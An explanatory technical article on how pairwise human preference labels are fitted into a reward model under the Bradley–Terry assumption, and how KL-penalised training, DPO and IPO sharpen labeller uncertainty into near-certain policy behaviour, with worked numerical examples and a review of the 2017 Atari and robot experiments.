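# How pairwise human judgements become a reward model, and what labeller uncertainty does to the policy trained on it

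## From a choice between two answers to a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's choices between outputs. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical model fitted to many such choices gives any answer a numerical score, and further training makes the system more likely to produce answers that score highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. Researchers first applied it to control problems and video games, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

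Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a practical reason for asking people to compare answers, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A person comparing two answers may be sure, guessing or almost indifferent, but the training procedure requires a number. The way the choice is turned into that number determines what happens to the person's doubt.

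### From the labeller's choice to the trained policy

Lambert shows two answers to a user who asks how to sleep better. The shorter one recommends a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a dark, quiet bedroom. The longer one uses lists with headings, and recommends dimming the lights for the last hour before bed, getting up at the same time every day, getting some morning light to set the body clock, and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. A labeller is a person, or a model standing in for one, who says which of two outputs is better. Suppose the labeller here picks the longer answer. The label for this comparison records that the labeller chose the longer answer to this prompt and rejected the shorter one.

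Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. The model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, and it takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose training method became standard, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

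In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In the last stage, the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Labellers take no part in this loop, so the reward model has to score answers that no person has compared, and any error in it becomes part of what the policy is trained to maximise.

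For that reason developers do not let the reward alone steer the training. They keep a frozen copy of the system as it stood before this stage, the reference policy, and charge the policy for moving away from it. For a prompt x and answers y, the training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy, and the average is over the answers that the policy writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of one half, a policy that writes one of them 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.37, and a policy that always writes it has a divergence of 0.69. The developers choose β, the strength of the KL penalty. The smaller β is, the further the reward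 can move the policy from where it started. How strongly the trained policy favours one answer over another therefore depends on the difference in their rewards divided by β.

Reward models fitted to comparisons are now one training signal among several. Lambert, writing in September 2026, places them beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem. Most new work, and a growing share of computing power, goes into this automatic kind of training. Developers still use comparisons where no program can check the answer, especially for style, tone and general helpfulness. DeepSeek combined the two in the last stage of training its reasoning model R1, using automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. Developers also use language models as judges, either to produce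 the labels or to replace the reward model, though according to Lambert they tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on tests of reward modelling. The balance between human and model labels in the latest systems is not public. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the labelled pairs. This method, direct preference optimisation, solves the same optimisation problem and relies on the same assumption about how people choose.

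### Handwriting, chess and the Bradley–Terry model

That assumption is much older than language models. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. In his model, each specimen makes an impression that varies around a typical value, and the observer prefers whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. The verdict therefore changes more often when the specimens are closer in merit, so the proportion of verdicts in favour of one can be used to measure the distance between them. Thurstone spaced his scale so that the impressions followed the normal curve.

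A year later, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to rate chess players in a tournament where some pairs have met more often than others. He gave each player a strength u, assumed that player A beats player B with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. He tested the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes the paper as far ahead of its time, and work on the subject mostly lapsed for about 25 years after it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, independently according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), and it is now named after them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces their paper's advice to judge differences between items by the logarithms of their strengths, which lie on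 a linear scale.

Those logarithms are what a reward model puts out. With r for log u, Zermelo's formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The reward gap between outputs A and B is the difference r(A) − r(B). The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that the probability of preferring A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 to 73 per cent and a gap of 3 to 95 per cent.

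### Fitting the rewards

The fitting procedure is Zermelo's: find the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. If a labeller chose answer c and rejected answer d, the model had given that outcome the probability σ(r(c) − r(d)). Treating the labels as independent, one multiplies these probabilities together. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each label then contributes

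loss = −log σ(r(c) − r(d))

Glickman notes that this is ordinary logistic regression, with a win or a loss as the outcome and a difference in strength as the predictor. A reward model differs only in that a neural network computes the strengths from the text. The loss is 0.69 when the gap in strength is 0, 0.05 when the gap is 3 in favour of the chosen answer, and 3.05 when it is 3 in the wrong direction. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly a label pushes on the gap. It equals one minus the probability that the model had already given to that label, so a label changes the gap more when the model had given it a low probability.

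Now suppose that many labellers judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A. Writing g for the reward gap, the average loss is

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of the loss is σ(g) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(g) = p, or equivalently where g = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of choosing A. When labels for the same pair conflict, the fitted score gap g reproduces the split between them. With enough repeated labels, doubt about which answer is better therefore appears as a small gap.

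A single label has no such balancing point, because the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. Zermelo's method has the same problem with a player who has won every game. A reward model scores many similar answers with the same parameters, so labels on other pairs help keep the gap from becoming extreme. Developers also most often train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, which limits the gap further.

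### Three answers and two win rates

Suppose there is a third answer about sleep, which merely tells the user to relax more. The long answer is A, the short one is B and this one-line answer is C. In this example, with invented figures, labellers prefer A to B in 60 per cent of comparisons and B to C in 75 per cent, and nobody has compared A with C.

| Pair | Share preferring the first | Odds | Reward gap |
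|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| B and C | 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| A and C (predicted) | 82% | 4.5 | 1.50 |

Dividing each share by its complement (60 by 40, 75 by 25) gives odds of 1.5 and 3, and each gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Gaps add along a chain, which is the same as multiplying the odds, so the combined odds are 1.5 times 3, or 4.5 to 1. That is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or 81.8 per cent. Thurstone's normal curve gives 82.3 per cent, so the choice between the two curves hardly matters here.

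The method is useful because it predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has judged, but these predictions rely on a strong assumption about how people choose. If labellers later compared A with C and preferred A only 65 per cent of the time, no three rewards could reproduce all three shares. The fitted rewards would be a compromise, and the gap between the rewards for A and B would depend partly on how labellers judged C.

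### What the score keeps and what it loses

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it affects neither the predictions nor the loss. Thurstone called the origin of his scale arbitrary, and Zermelo had to fix the sum of the strengths before his equations had a single solution. In RLHF, labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant may even differ from one prompt to the next. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself. It is not evidence that an answer is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the one shown beside it, so both may be wrong.

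A single scale also forces preferences to be transitive, so if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. Suppose labellers prefer A to B for its thoroughness, B to C for its substance and C to A for its brevity, each 60 per cent of the time. To match those rates, the preferred answer in each pair would need a reward 0.41 higher than the other, but the three differences around the loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, as if labellers had no preference.

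Researchers dispute how often real preferences behave like this. A 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that a single utility number can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of these axioms, because they drift while people label, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can become intransitive when the material is complex. He also describes the Bradley–Terry form, in the book, as a useful approximation that often works well. Both claims can hold, because a model can predict most choices and still misrepresent the minority in which several qualities compete.

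A single reward combines accuracy, helpfulness, tone, length and format, so information about each separate quality is lost. An accurate but curt answer and a pleasant but vague one may receive the same reward. Further training can then raise the reward by increasing whichever quality is easiest to change, and length is a familiar example.

A single score also loses information about uncertainty. A win rate depends on both how far apart two items are and how consistently people perceive them, so a modest win rate may come from a small difference perceived consistently or a large one perceived inconsistently. Thurstone separated distance from consistency by giving each specimen its own spread of impressions. In his example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, one distance is only two-thirds of another, yet observers notice both differences in 71 per cent of comparisons because their impressions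 of some specimens vary more than their impressions of others. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for this spread, so it assigns both pairs the same gap, 0.90.

### Where a label's uncertainty comes from

The loss uses only labels. A label records the labeller's judgement, which is what he or she thought at that moment. That judgement can differ from the labeller's intent, which is what he or she would choose on reflection and with the relevant facts. In the sleep example, the label is a mark beside the longer answer. The labeller may have judged that the longer answer looked more thorough. The intent was presumably to pick the advice that would help the user sleep, and a labeller who knew more about insomnia might have found it in the shorter answer.

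A label can differ from the labeller's judgement because of the form in which people must answer. Some interfaces offer no tie, so an indifferent labeller has to choose a side. Others let the labeller mark how much better one answer is, but developers most commonly reduce these grades to chosen and rejected before training. The judgement can also differ from the labeller's intent, through haste, a weakness for tidy formatting or ignorance. Lambert cites a related distinction from economics, Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice is not the same thing as a preference. He also asks whether labellers follow their written instructions or their own values. Labellers who follow instructions against their own taste produce labels that express the developer's wishes. A policy can therefore agree with nearly every label and still fail the labeller's intent, and it can sometimes serve that intent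 better by departing from a label.

A label can be uncertain because the two answers are about equally good. The labeller understands both but might choose differently tomorrow. Thurstone built his scale on this kind of wavering, and a small reward gap describes it accurately. A label can also be uncertain because the labeller lacks knowledge. Someone who has no idea whether morning light affects the body clock may still have to decide which answer gives better advice. A small reward gap may then be inaccurate, because one answer may be far better than the other, and the labeller would no longer be in doubt after looking the matter up.

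People can disagree even when each is quite certain. For example, some users want a checklist and others want two plain sentences. Thurstone recognised this problem when he extended his method from one observer to a group. He thought this was safe only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen. Finally, labellers make slips, recording the opposite of a clear preference because they misread the order of the answers or click the wrong button.

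Each of these calls for a different response. If the two answers are nearly equal, either will do. Labellers who don't know the subject need facts, or better-informed labellers should replace them. If labellers disagree, someone has to decide whose preference should count, and slips need correcting. Yet all four can produce the same figures, such as 60 of 100 labels favouring A and a fitted score gap of 0.41. Every labeller may be unsure but lean slightly towards A. They may know nothing of the subject and be drawn to the longer text. A firm majority of 60 may disagree with a firm minority of 40. Or all 100 may be sure that A is better, but a confusing interface makes 40 of them press the wrong button.

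More labels of the right kind could separate the cases. Asking the same person twice would show wavering and many slips, asking several people twice would show stable disagreement, and supplying the missing facts would show ignorance. A single label allows none of these checks. It records only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, not the 60 per cent, and it enters the loss in the same way whether the labeller was certain, torn, ignorant or careless.

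## How a 60 per cent judgement becomes near-certain behaviour

With enough labels, a reward model can reproduce a 60 per cent preference for the longer sleep answer as a reward gap of 0.41. The policy trained on that gap may write the longer answer 98 per cent of the time. The increase comes from the last stage of training, which balances the reward against the KL penalty. With only two possible answers, we can calculate the increase exactly.

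### Two equally likely answers

Suppose the policy can write only two answers, A and B, and the reference policy writes each of them half the time. Let q be the probability that the trained policy writes A. Training then maximises

q r(A) + (1 − q) r(B) − β [q log(2q) + (1 − q) log(2(1 − q))]

The first two terms are the average reward, and the bracket is the KL divergence from the even split. A small increase in q changes the total at the rate

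r(A) − r(B) − β log(q / (1 − q))

At q = 1/2 the logarithm is zero, so any gap in favour of A makes it worthwhile to write A more often. As q approaches 1 the logarithm grows without limit, and the penalty eventually outweighs any finite gap. The best q lies where the rate is zero, which means that the log-odds of writing A equal the reward gap divided by β. Under the Bradley–Terry model the gap is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labellers who prefer A. Therefore

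q / (1 − q) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The policy's odds are the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/β. The table gives the resulting probability of writing A.

| Labellers preferring A | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 69.0% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
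| 80% | 66.7% | 80% | 94.1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1 the policy matches the labellers' split, and above 1 its split is closer to even than theirs. At β = 0.1 the exponent is ten, so a 60 per cent preference, or odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes odds of about 58 to 1. A 51 per cent preference becomes 60 per cent. Without any penalty the policy would write A every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show why some penalty is necessary.

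The penalty has so little effect at β = 0.1 because it stays small even when the policy is nearly certain. Moving from an even split to 98.3 per cent raises the average reward by 0.196 and the penalty by 0.061. Even for a policy that never writes B, the penalty is only 0.069, since the divergence from an even split between two answers cannot exceed 0.69.

With any number of answers, the best policy is

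π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the reference policy tilted by the exponentiated reward. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging it leaves log Z minus the KL divergence between the policy and the formula above. No choice of policy affects Z, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical.

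The result assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. Developers may stop training before that point, so the table shows the endpoint of training, which an actual system may not reach.

Whether 98 per cent is a bad outcome depends on where the 60 per cent came from. If every labeller preferred A but 40 in 100 pressed the wrong button, the sharpened policy is closer to their intent than one that reproduces the 60/40 split. If none of them knew which advice was sound and most leaned towards the longer text, training has turned a guess into near-certain behaviour. If labellers firmly disagree, whether the policy should reproduce their proportions at all is a separate question.

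### Small errors in the gap

The policy's log-odds are the gap divided by β, so any error in the gap is also divided by β. An error of e multiplies the odds by exp(e / β). If e = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4.

An error of this size changes the reward model's predictions only slightly but can change the policy a lot. If labellers are evenly split between A and B, the true gap is 0, and a reward model with a fitted gap of 0.2 predicts that 55 per cent will choose A. The policy trained on it writes A 88 per cent of the time. If labellers slightly prefer B, with a true gap of −0.1, the same error raises the policy's share of A from 27 to 73 per cent. The error matters most for pairs like these, where labellers are close to evenly divided. For a 60 per cent preference for A, an error of 0.2 in A's favour raises the policy's share only from 98.3 to 99.8 per cent.

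Errors of this size can occur even when a pair has many labels. If 60 of 100 independent labels favour A, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2 from sampling alone. At β = 0.1, the policy would choose A over B 89 per cent of the time if the estimate were one standard error lower, and 99.8 per cent if it were one standard error higher.

### One label per pair

Few pairs receive close to 100 labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports that developers typically compare each answer with another only once, so N answers come with about N/2 comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers of competing language models, 130 systems had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per system.

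Azar and colleagues show that such sparse labels can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose that labellers always prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model reaches a probability of 1 only with an infinite reward gap, and dividing that gap by β leaves it infinite, so the best policy never writes B, whether β is 0.1 or 100. A single label has the same effect, because one comparison out of one favours the chosen answer. If the true preference for A is 80 per cent, a single label favours A four times out of five, and three labels all favour A about half the time. When the labels all agree, a fit to that pair alone treats the 80 per cent preference as unanimous.

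Shared parameters and limited training usually keep a reward model from going that far. Azar and colleagues argue that this incomplete fit to the labels is crucial to keeping RLHF policies near the reference policy. The safeguard is partly accidental, and the size of the final gap depends on how long the developers trained the reward model as well as on how doubtful the labellers were.

Because a reward model shares parameters across pairs, it can also recover labellers' real uncertainty. If a hundred similar pairs have one label each, and 60 of the labels favour the longer answer, a network that does not distinguish between the pairs will fit a reward gap near 0.41 to all of them. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that, given enough comparisons and some assumptions about how smoothly the true reward varies, the network's gaps converge on the true ones.

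The estimated reward gap converges most slowly where labellers nearly all agree. The error in the gap is roughly the error in the predicted probability divided by p(1 − p), so it grows as p(1 − p) shrinks near certainty. Predicting 51 per cent instead of 50 puts the gap off by 0.04, but predicting 99 instead of 98 puts it off by 0.70, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the policy's odds by more than a thousand. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly similar in quality.

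### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lacks the protection of an incompletely fitted reward model. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) sets out its derivation, which runs the formula for the best policy backwards. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is very hard to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, write

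h = log(π(c) / π_ref(c)) − log(π(d) / π_ref(d))

so that h measures how far training has shifted the policy towards c relative to d. The reward gap is then βh. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss, −log σ(βh), which developers can minimise by adjusting the policy directly.

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and training with a reward model have the same best policy, even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the reward-fitting loss has a minimum. With one label per pair and nothing else to limit the reward gap, that loss has no minimum. The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, so training drives the probability of the rejected answer towards zero. A larger β makes the loss flatten sooner but does not limit h.

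To demonstrate this, Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three answers with one label for each pair. The labels put the first answer above the second and third, and the second above the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on the first answer at every penalty strength they tried, across ten random seeds. They think the reverse problem is more common in real data, where an answer that happens never to win a comparison, perhaps because it appeared only once, loses all its probability.

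Their remedy starts from the observation that log-odds stretch the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share preferring an answer adds as much reward as a rise from 99 to 99.33 per cent. Azar and colleagues use the win rate itself as the reward, which cannot exceed 1. They call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO), and its loss for one label is, up to a constant factor,

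(h − 1 / (2β))²

This loss has its minimum at a finite shift, so a single label moves the policy only a set distance. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) points out, the squared term discourages the policy's probability ratios from moving too far from the reference policy's, and DPO's loss does not.

For two equally likely answers with a share p preferring A, the IPO policy has log-odds of (p − 1/2) / β. At β = 0.1, a 60 per cent preference gives 73 per cent, compared with 98 per cent under the Bradley–Terry gap. A unanimous preference gives 99.3 per cent at β = 0.1 but only 62 per cent at β = 1, whereas DPO would give 100 per cent at both settings. IPO thus restores the effect of β, but developers who choose a small β will still get near-certain behaviour from a strong preference. No value of β makes the policy match every share. At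 β = 0.25 it comes close for shares near one half, but gives 88 per cent for a unanimous preference.

These experiments used a handful of abstract answers, and Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work. Another proposal replaces the KL divergence penalty with a chi-squared divergence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this gives a method with a proof of robustness to overoptimisation, which standard DPO lacks. The chi-squared measure averages the ratio π(y) / π_ref(y), whereas the KL divergence averages its logarithm, so the chi-squared measure penalises the policy far more for giving answers that the reference policy almost never writes.

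### A reference policy with its own leanings

So far the reference policy has written A and B equally often. In general its odds multiply the result:

policy odds = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the reference policy writes B 99 times for every A, a policy trained at β = 1 on a 60 per cent preference for A will write A about 1.5 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, in which a policy practically disregards a minority preference. The same mechanism can suppress a majority preference, as it does in this example. A reference policy that strongly favours one of the answers is enough to cause it, even without a small β or an error in the reward model.

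Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances in two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and found that one was often vastly more probable than the other under the reference policy, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect differences in length are responsible. A language model calculates an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, so if each extra word had a probability of one half, an answer ten words longer would be about a thousand times less probable.

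This measurement probably exaggerates the practical problem. It compares two exact texts, but there are many more possible long answers than short ones, so a policy can give each long answer a tiny probability and still write long answers most of the time.

Changing the type of divergence does not remove the reference policy's influence, so Xiao and colleagues take the reference policy out of the penalty. They look for a term that would make the best policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, and show that, apart from constants, only the negative logarithm of the policy's own probability will do. Training then maximises the average of

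r(y) − log π(y)

and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). With two answers, a 60 per cent preference yields 60 per cent. They want this only for questions with no single correct answer, since nobody benefits from a system that gives a wrong answer in proportion to the labellers who chose it.

The method produced unnatural text when applied directly to language, and one sample just repeated the word "thank". Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and staying close to the reference policy had kept the system from producing them. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is low for natural text, rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to answers whose probability under the reference policy exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

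They measured success by the divergence between the policy's preferences and those of the reward model. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57, or by about 29 per cent. On OPT-1.3B, it fell by 24 per cent at β = 1 and by 41 per cent at β = 0.1. For runs below β = 1, however, they first divided the fitted reward by β, so at β = 0.1 the policy was being matched to preferences already sharpened tenfold. None of these figures measures how closely the policy matches people's preferences. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the method also more than doubled the average length of the answers and made them less varied by the entropy measure, although the new term is meant to encourage variety.

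### When the right order is enough

Errors in the size of the gap between rewards do not affect some uses of a reward model. In best-of-n sampling, a system writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Doubling or cubing every reward does not change which answer is chosen. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order consistent if it ranks any two answers in the same order as the true reward. They argue that order consistency is enough for this kind of sampling-based optimisation, and that the Bradley–Terry model solves a harder problem than necessary by also estimating the probabilities.

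A simpler proposed alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. This score can rank answers well even if the differences between scores don't correspond to the share of labellers who prefer one answer to another.

KL-penalised training is more sensitive to changes in the rewards. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so at β = 0.1 it would take a 55 per cent preference from 88 to 98 per cent in the trained policy. If a transformation stretches some reward gaps more than others, no single β can undo its effect on the policy.

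Best-of-n sampling discards labeller uncertainty more completely than a small β does, because it uses only the order of the rewards. Suppose a system writes A and B equally often, and A has the slightly higher reward. With six samples, the user sees B only if all six are B, so A appears 98.4 per cent of the time. A 60 per cent preference at β = 0.1 gives about the same figure, but under best-of-n the figure would be identical for a preference of 51 per cent or 99 per cent. An error of 0.2 in the reward gap has no effect unless it reverses the order, in which case the user sees the worse answer 98.4 per cent of the time.

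The two aims also call for different labels. Pairs of answers close in quality help to estimate the size of a gap, but labellers more often misjudge which answer is better. In a worked example by Sun and colleagues, where quality is normally distributed, labellers choose the better answer 67 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the variance in quality is ten times as large. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different prompts, which under fairly general assumptions widens the differences in quality and makes more labels correct.

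### Measuring whether the gaps are right

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. Among all pairs with a fitted gap of 0.41, for instance, labellers should choose the higher-scoring answer 60 per cent of the time. Benchmarks for reward models usually count how often the model scores the preferred answer higher, which checks the order of the scores but not the size of the gap. If every gap were twice as large as it should be, the model would have the same accuracy but would predict 69 per cent where it should predict 60.

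Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that the calibration of reward models on a popular RLHF benchmark correlates strongly, though imperfectly, with their accuracy. The more accurate of two reward models will therefore often be the better calibrated one, but accuracy cannot replace a direct check of calibration.

If every gap is too large by the same factor, multiplying β by that factor corrects the policy. Xiao and colleagues similarly suggest that β may be useful for calibrating an imperfect reward, even if it introduces bias when the reward is exact. Errors that vary from pair to pair are harder to correct, and a calibration test can miss them because it averages over pairs with the same prediction. Thies and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain in two kinds of weather. If it rains on 20 per cent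 of days in one and 40 per cent in the other, the forecaster may still appear calibrated.

The equivalent mistake in a reward model could have a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose the model predicts 60 per cent for two equally common groups of pairs, while the true preferences are 50 per cent in one and 70 per cent in the other. Its predictions are right on average. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the trained policy would choose the favoured answer 98.3 per cent of the time in both groups. Rewards that matched the true preferences would have given 50 per cent in the first group and 99.98 per cent in the second. Thies and colleagues leave the effects of miscalibration on trained systems to future research.

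## The 2017 robot and Atari experiments

In real training, labels arrive while the policy is still changing, and some of them are wrong. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced both problems when they applied the method to deep reinforcement learning, where large neural networks learn by trial and error. They trained simulated robots to move and policies to play Atari video games. Each task had a programmed reward, such as the game's score. The researchers hid this true reward from the policy and used it only to measure the results.

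Three processes ran side by side. In the first, the policy acted in the simulator and learned to maximise the reward model's output. The second showed a labeller pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. The third kept refitting the reward model to the labels. The labellers were mostly contractors with a short description of the task, and they averaged three to five seconds per pair. According to *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a labeller had to review around 0.1 per cent of the policy's behaviour.

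The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's reward was the sum of those scores. Clips in the Atari games had 25 moments. The Bradley–Terry formula then used the difference between two clips' sums. One label isn't enough to tell which moments made a clip better, so the model had to learn each moment's contribution by fitting many labels together. Comparing single frames would have removed this ambiguity, but the robot tasks would have needed far more comparisons for the same results.

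Christiano and colleagues trained the policy from random behaviour, with no KL penalty towards a reference policy. Apart from a small bonus for varied behaviour, little limited how far training pushed the policy towards the highest predicted reward. They also rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread, so doubling every reward gap would not have changed the policy's training. Rescaling preserved the relative sizes of the gaps but removed information about how consistent the labellers were overall.

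### Ties, "can't tell" and slips

The labeller had four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. A tie was recorded as half a vote for each clip, a simple soft label, which is a probability instead of a plain win or loss. In fitting the reward model, a tie is treated like two labellers choosing opposite clips, so it pulls the two clips' rewards together. Christiano and colleagues note that ties carry significant information as long as they are not too common.

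"Can't tell" removed the pair from the data. The contractors' instructions for one task, balancing a pendulum, show the difference between the two buttons. They warned of many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen. In the first case the labeller can see that both clips are equally bad, and in the second he or she lacks the facts. A forced choice would have merged the two. There was still no button for a slight leaning. (Whether unsure labels are worth keeping became a question again with language models.)

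For slips, the researchers assumed that labellers answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so for a reward gap g the predicted probability becomes

0.9 σ(g) + 0.05

and always lies between 5 and 95 per cent. Their reason was that people make some mistakes however obvious the comparison is. The plain Bradley–Terry model has no room for this. At a gap of 5 it gives a contrary label a probability of 0.7 per cent, and the loss then pushes hard to accommodate it.

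The allowance changes how strongly a surprising label pulls on the gap. With g now the gap in favour of the clip that the labeller chose, the strength of the pull is

0.9 σ(g) (1 − σ(g)) / (0.9 σ(g) + 0.05)

| Gap in favour of the chosen clip | Pull, plain Bradley–Terry | Pull, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
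| −10 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

With the allowance for labeller error, a label's pull on the rewards is strongest when the gap is about 1.5 in the wrong direction. Beyond that the pull fades, because labeller error becomes the more likely explanation for the disagreement. This protects the rewards when a contractor hits the wrong key, but it also weakens the effect of a correct label that contradicts a confident mistake in the reward model.

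The cap limits the prediction but not the reward gap. If 90 of 100 labels favour one clip, the plain model fits a gap of 2.20 and the adjusted model a gap of 2.83, because the adjusted model treats some of the dissenting labels as slips. If 95 or more favour it, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The allowance therefore widens the gap when a strong majority agrees, which is only right if the minority labels were slips. The researchers had to limit the gaps by other means, chiefly a penalty on large network weights, which they adjusted by testing the model on held-out labels.

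In a follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept the same formula and observed mistake rates of 5 to 10 per cent among their human labellers. The formula assumes that labellers answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which produces mistakes in only 5 per cent of clear comparisons, so if anything it slightly overestimated their accuracy. Simulated mistakes at the observed rates made little difference in most games but significantly harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare.

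### Asking where the predictors disagree

Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models instead of one, each to its own random sample of the labels, and trained the policy on the average of their normalised outputs. The spread of the three models' predictions for a pair of clips measured the uncertainty that more labels could reduce, which the labels themselves don't record. Suppose all three models give clip A a 50 per cent chance of beating clip B, while for another pair they give 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The average is 50 per cent for both pairs. The first pair may be a close call, but for the second, the labels collected so far don't establish which clip people prefer. The researchers drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and sent labellers the ones on which the predictions varied most.

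On some tasks, policies did better when the researchers picked the pairs at random than when they used the ensemble to pick them. Ibarz and colleagues found that using the ensemble gave no gain over random choice, and dropped it because it slowed down the updates.

One possible reason is that predictors can disagree about pairs whose labels would provide little information. If one predictor gives A a 45 per cent chance and another gives it 55, their predicted winners differ, but the labeller's answer will be close to a coin toss. Information gain corrects for this by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual predictions from the uncertainty of the average prediction. The result is 0.007 bits for 45 and 55 per cent, and 0.53 bits for 10 and 90 per cent.

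Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested this rule on twelve control tasks with five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, using mostly synthetic labels. They still describe ensemble disagreement as the most common rule based on uncertainty. Of their three rules for choosing questions, only information gain did at least about as well as random selection with all five methods. Its advantage was statistically clear for three methods, including ensembles, and unclear for the other two, including their own.

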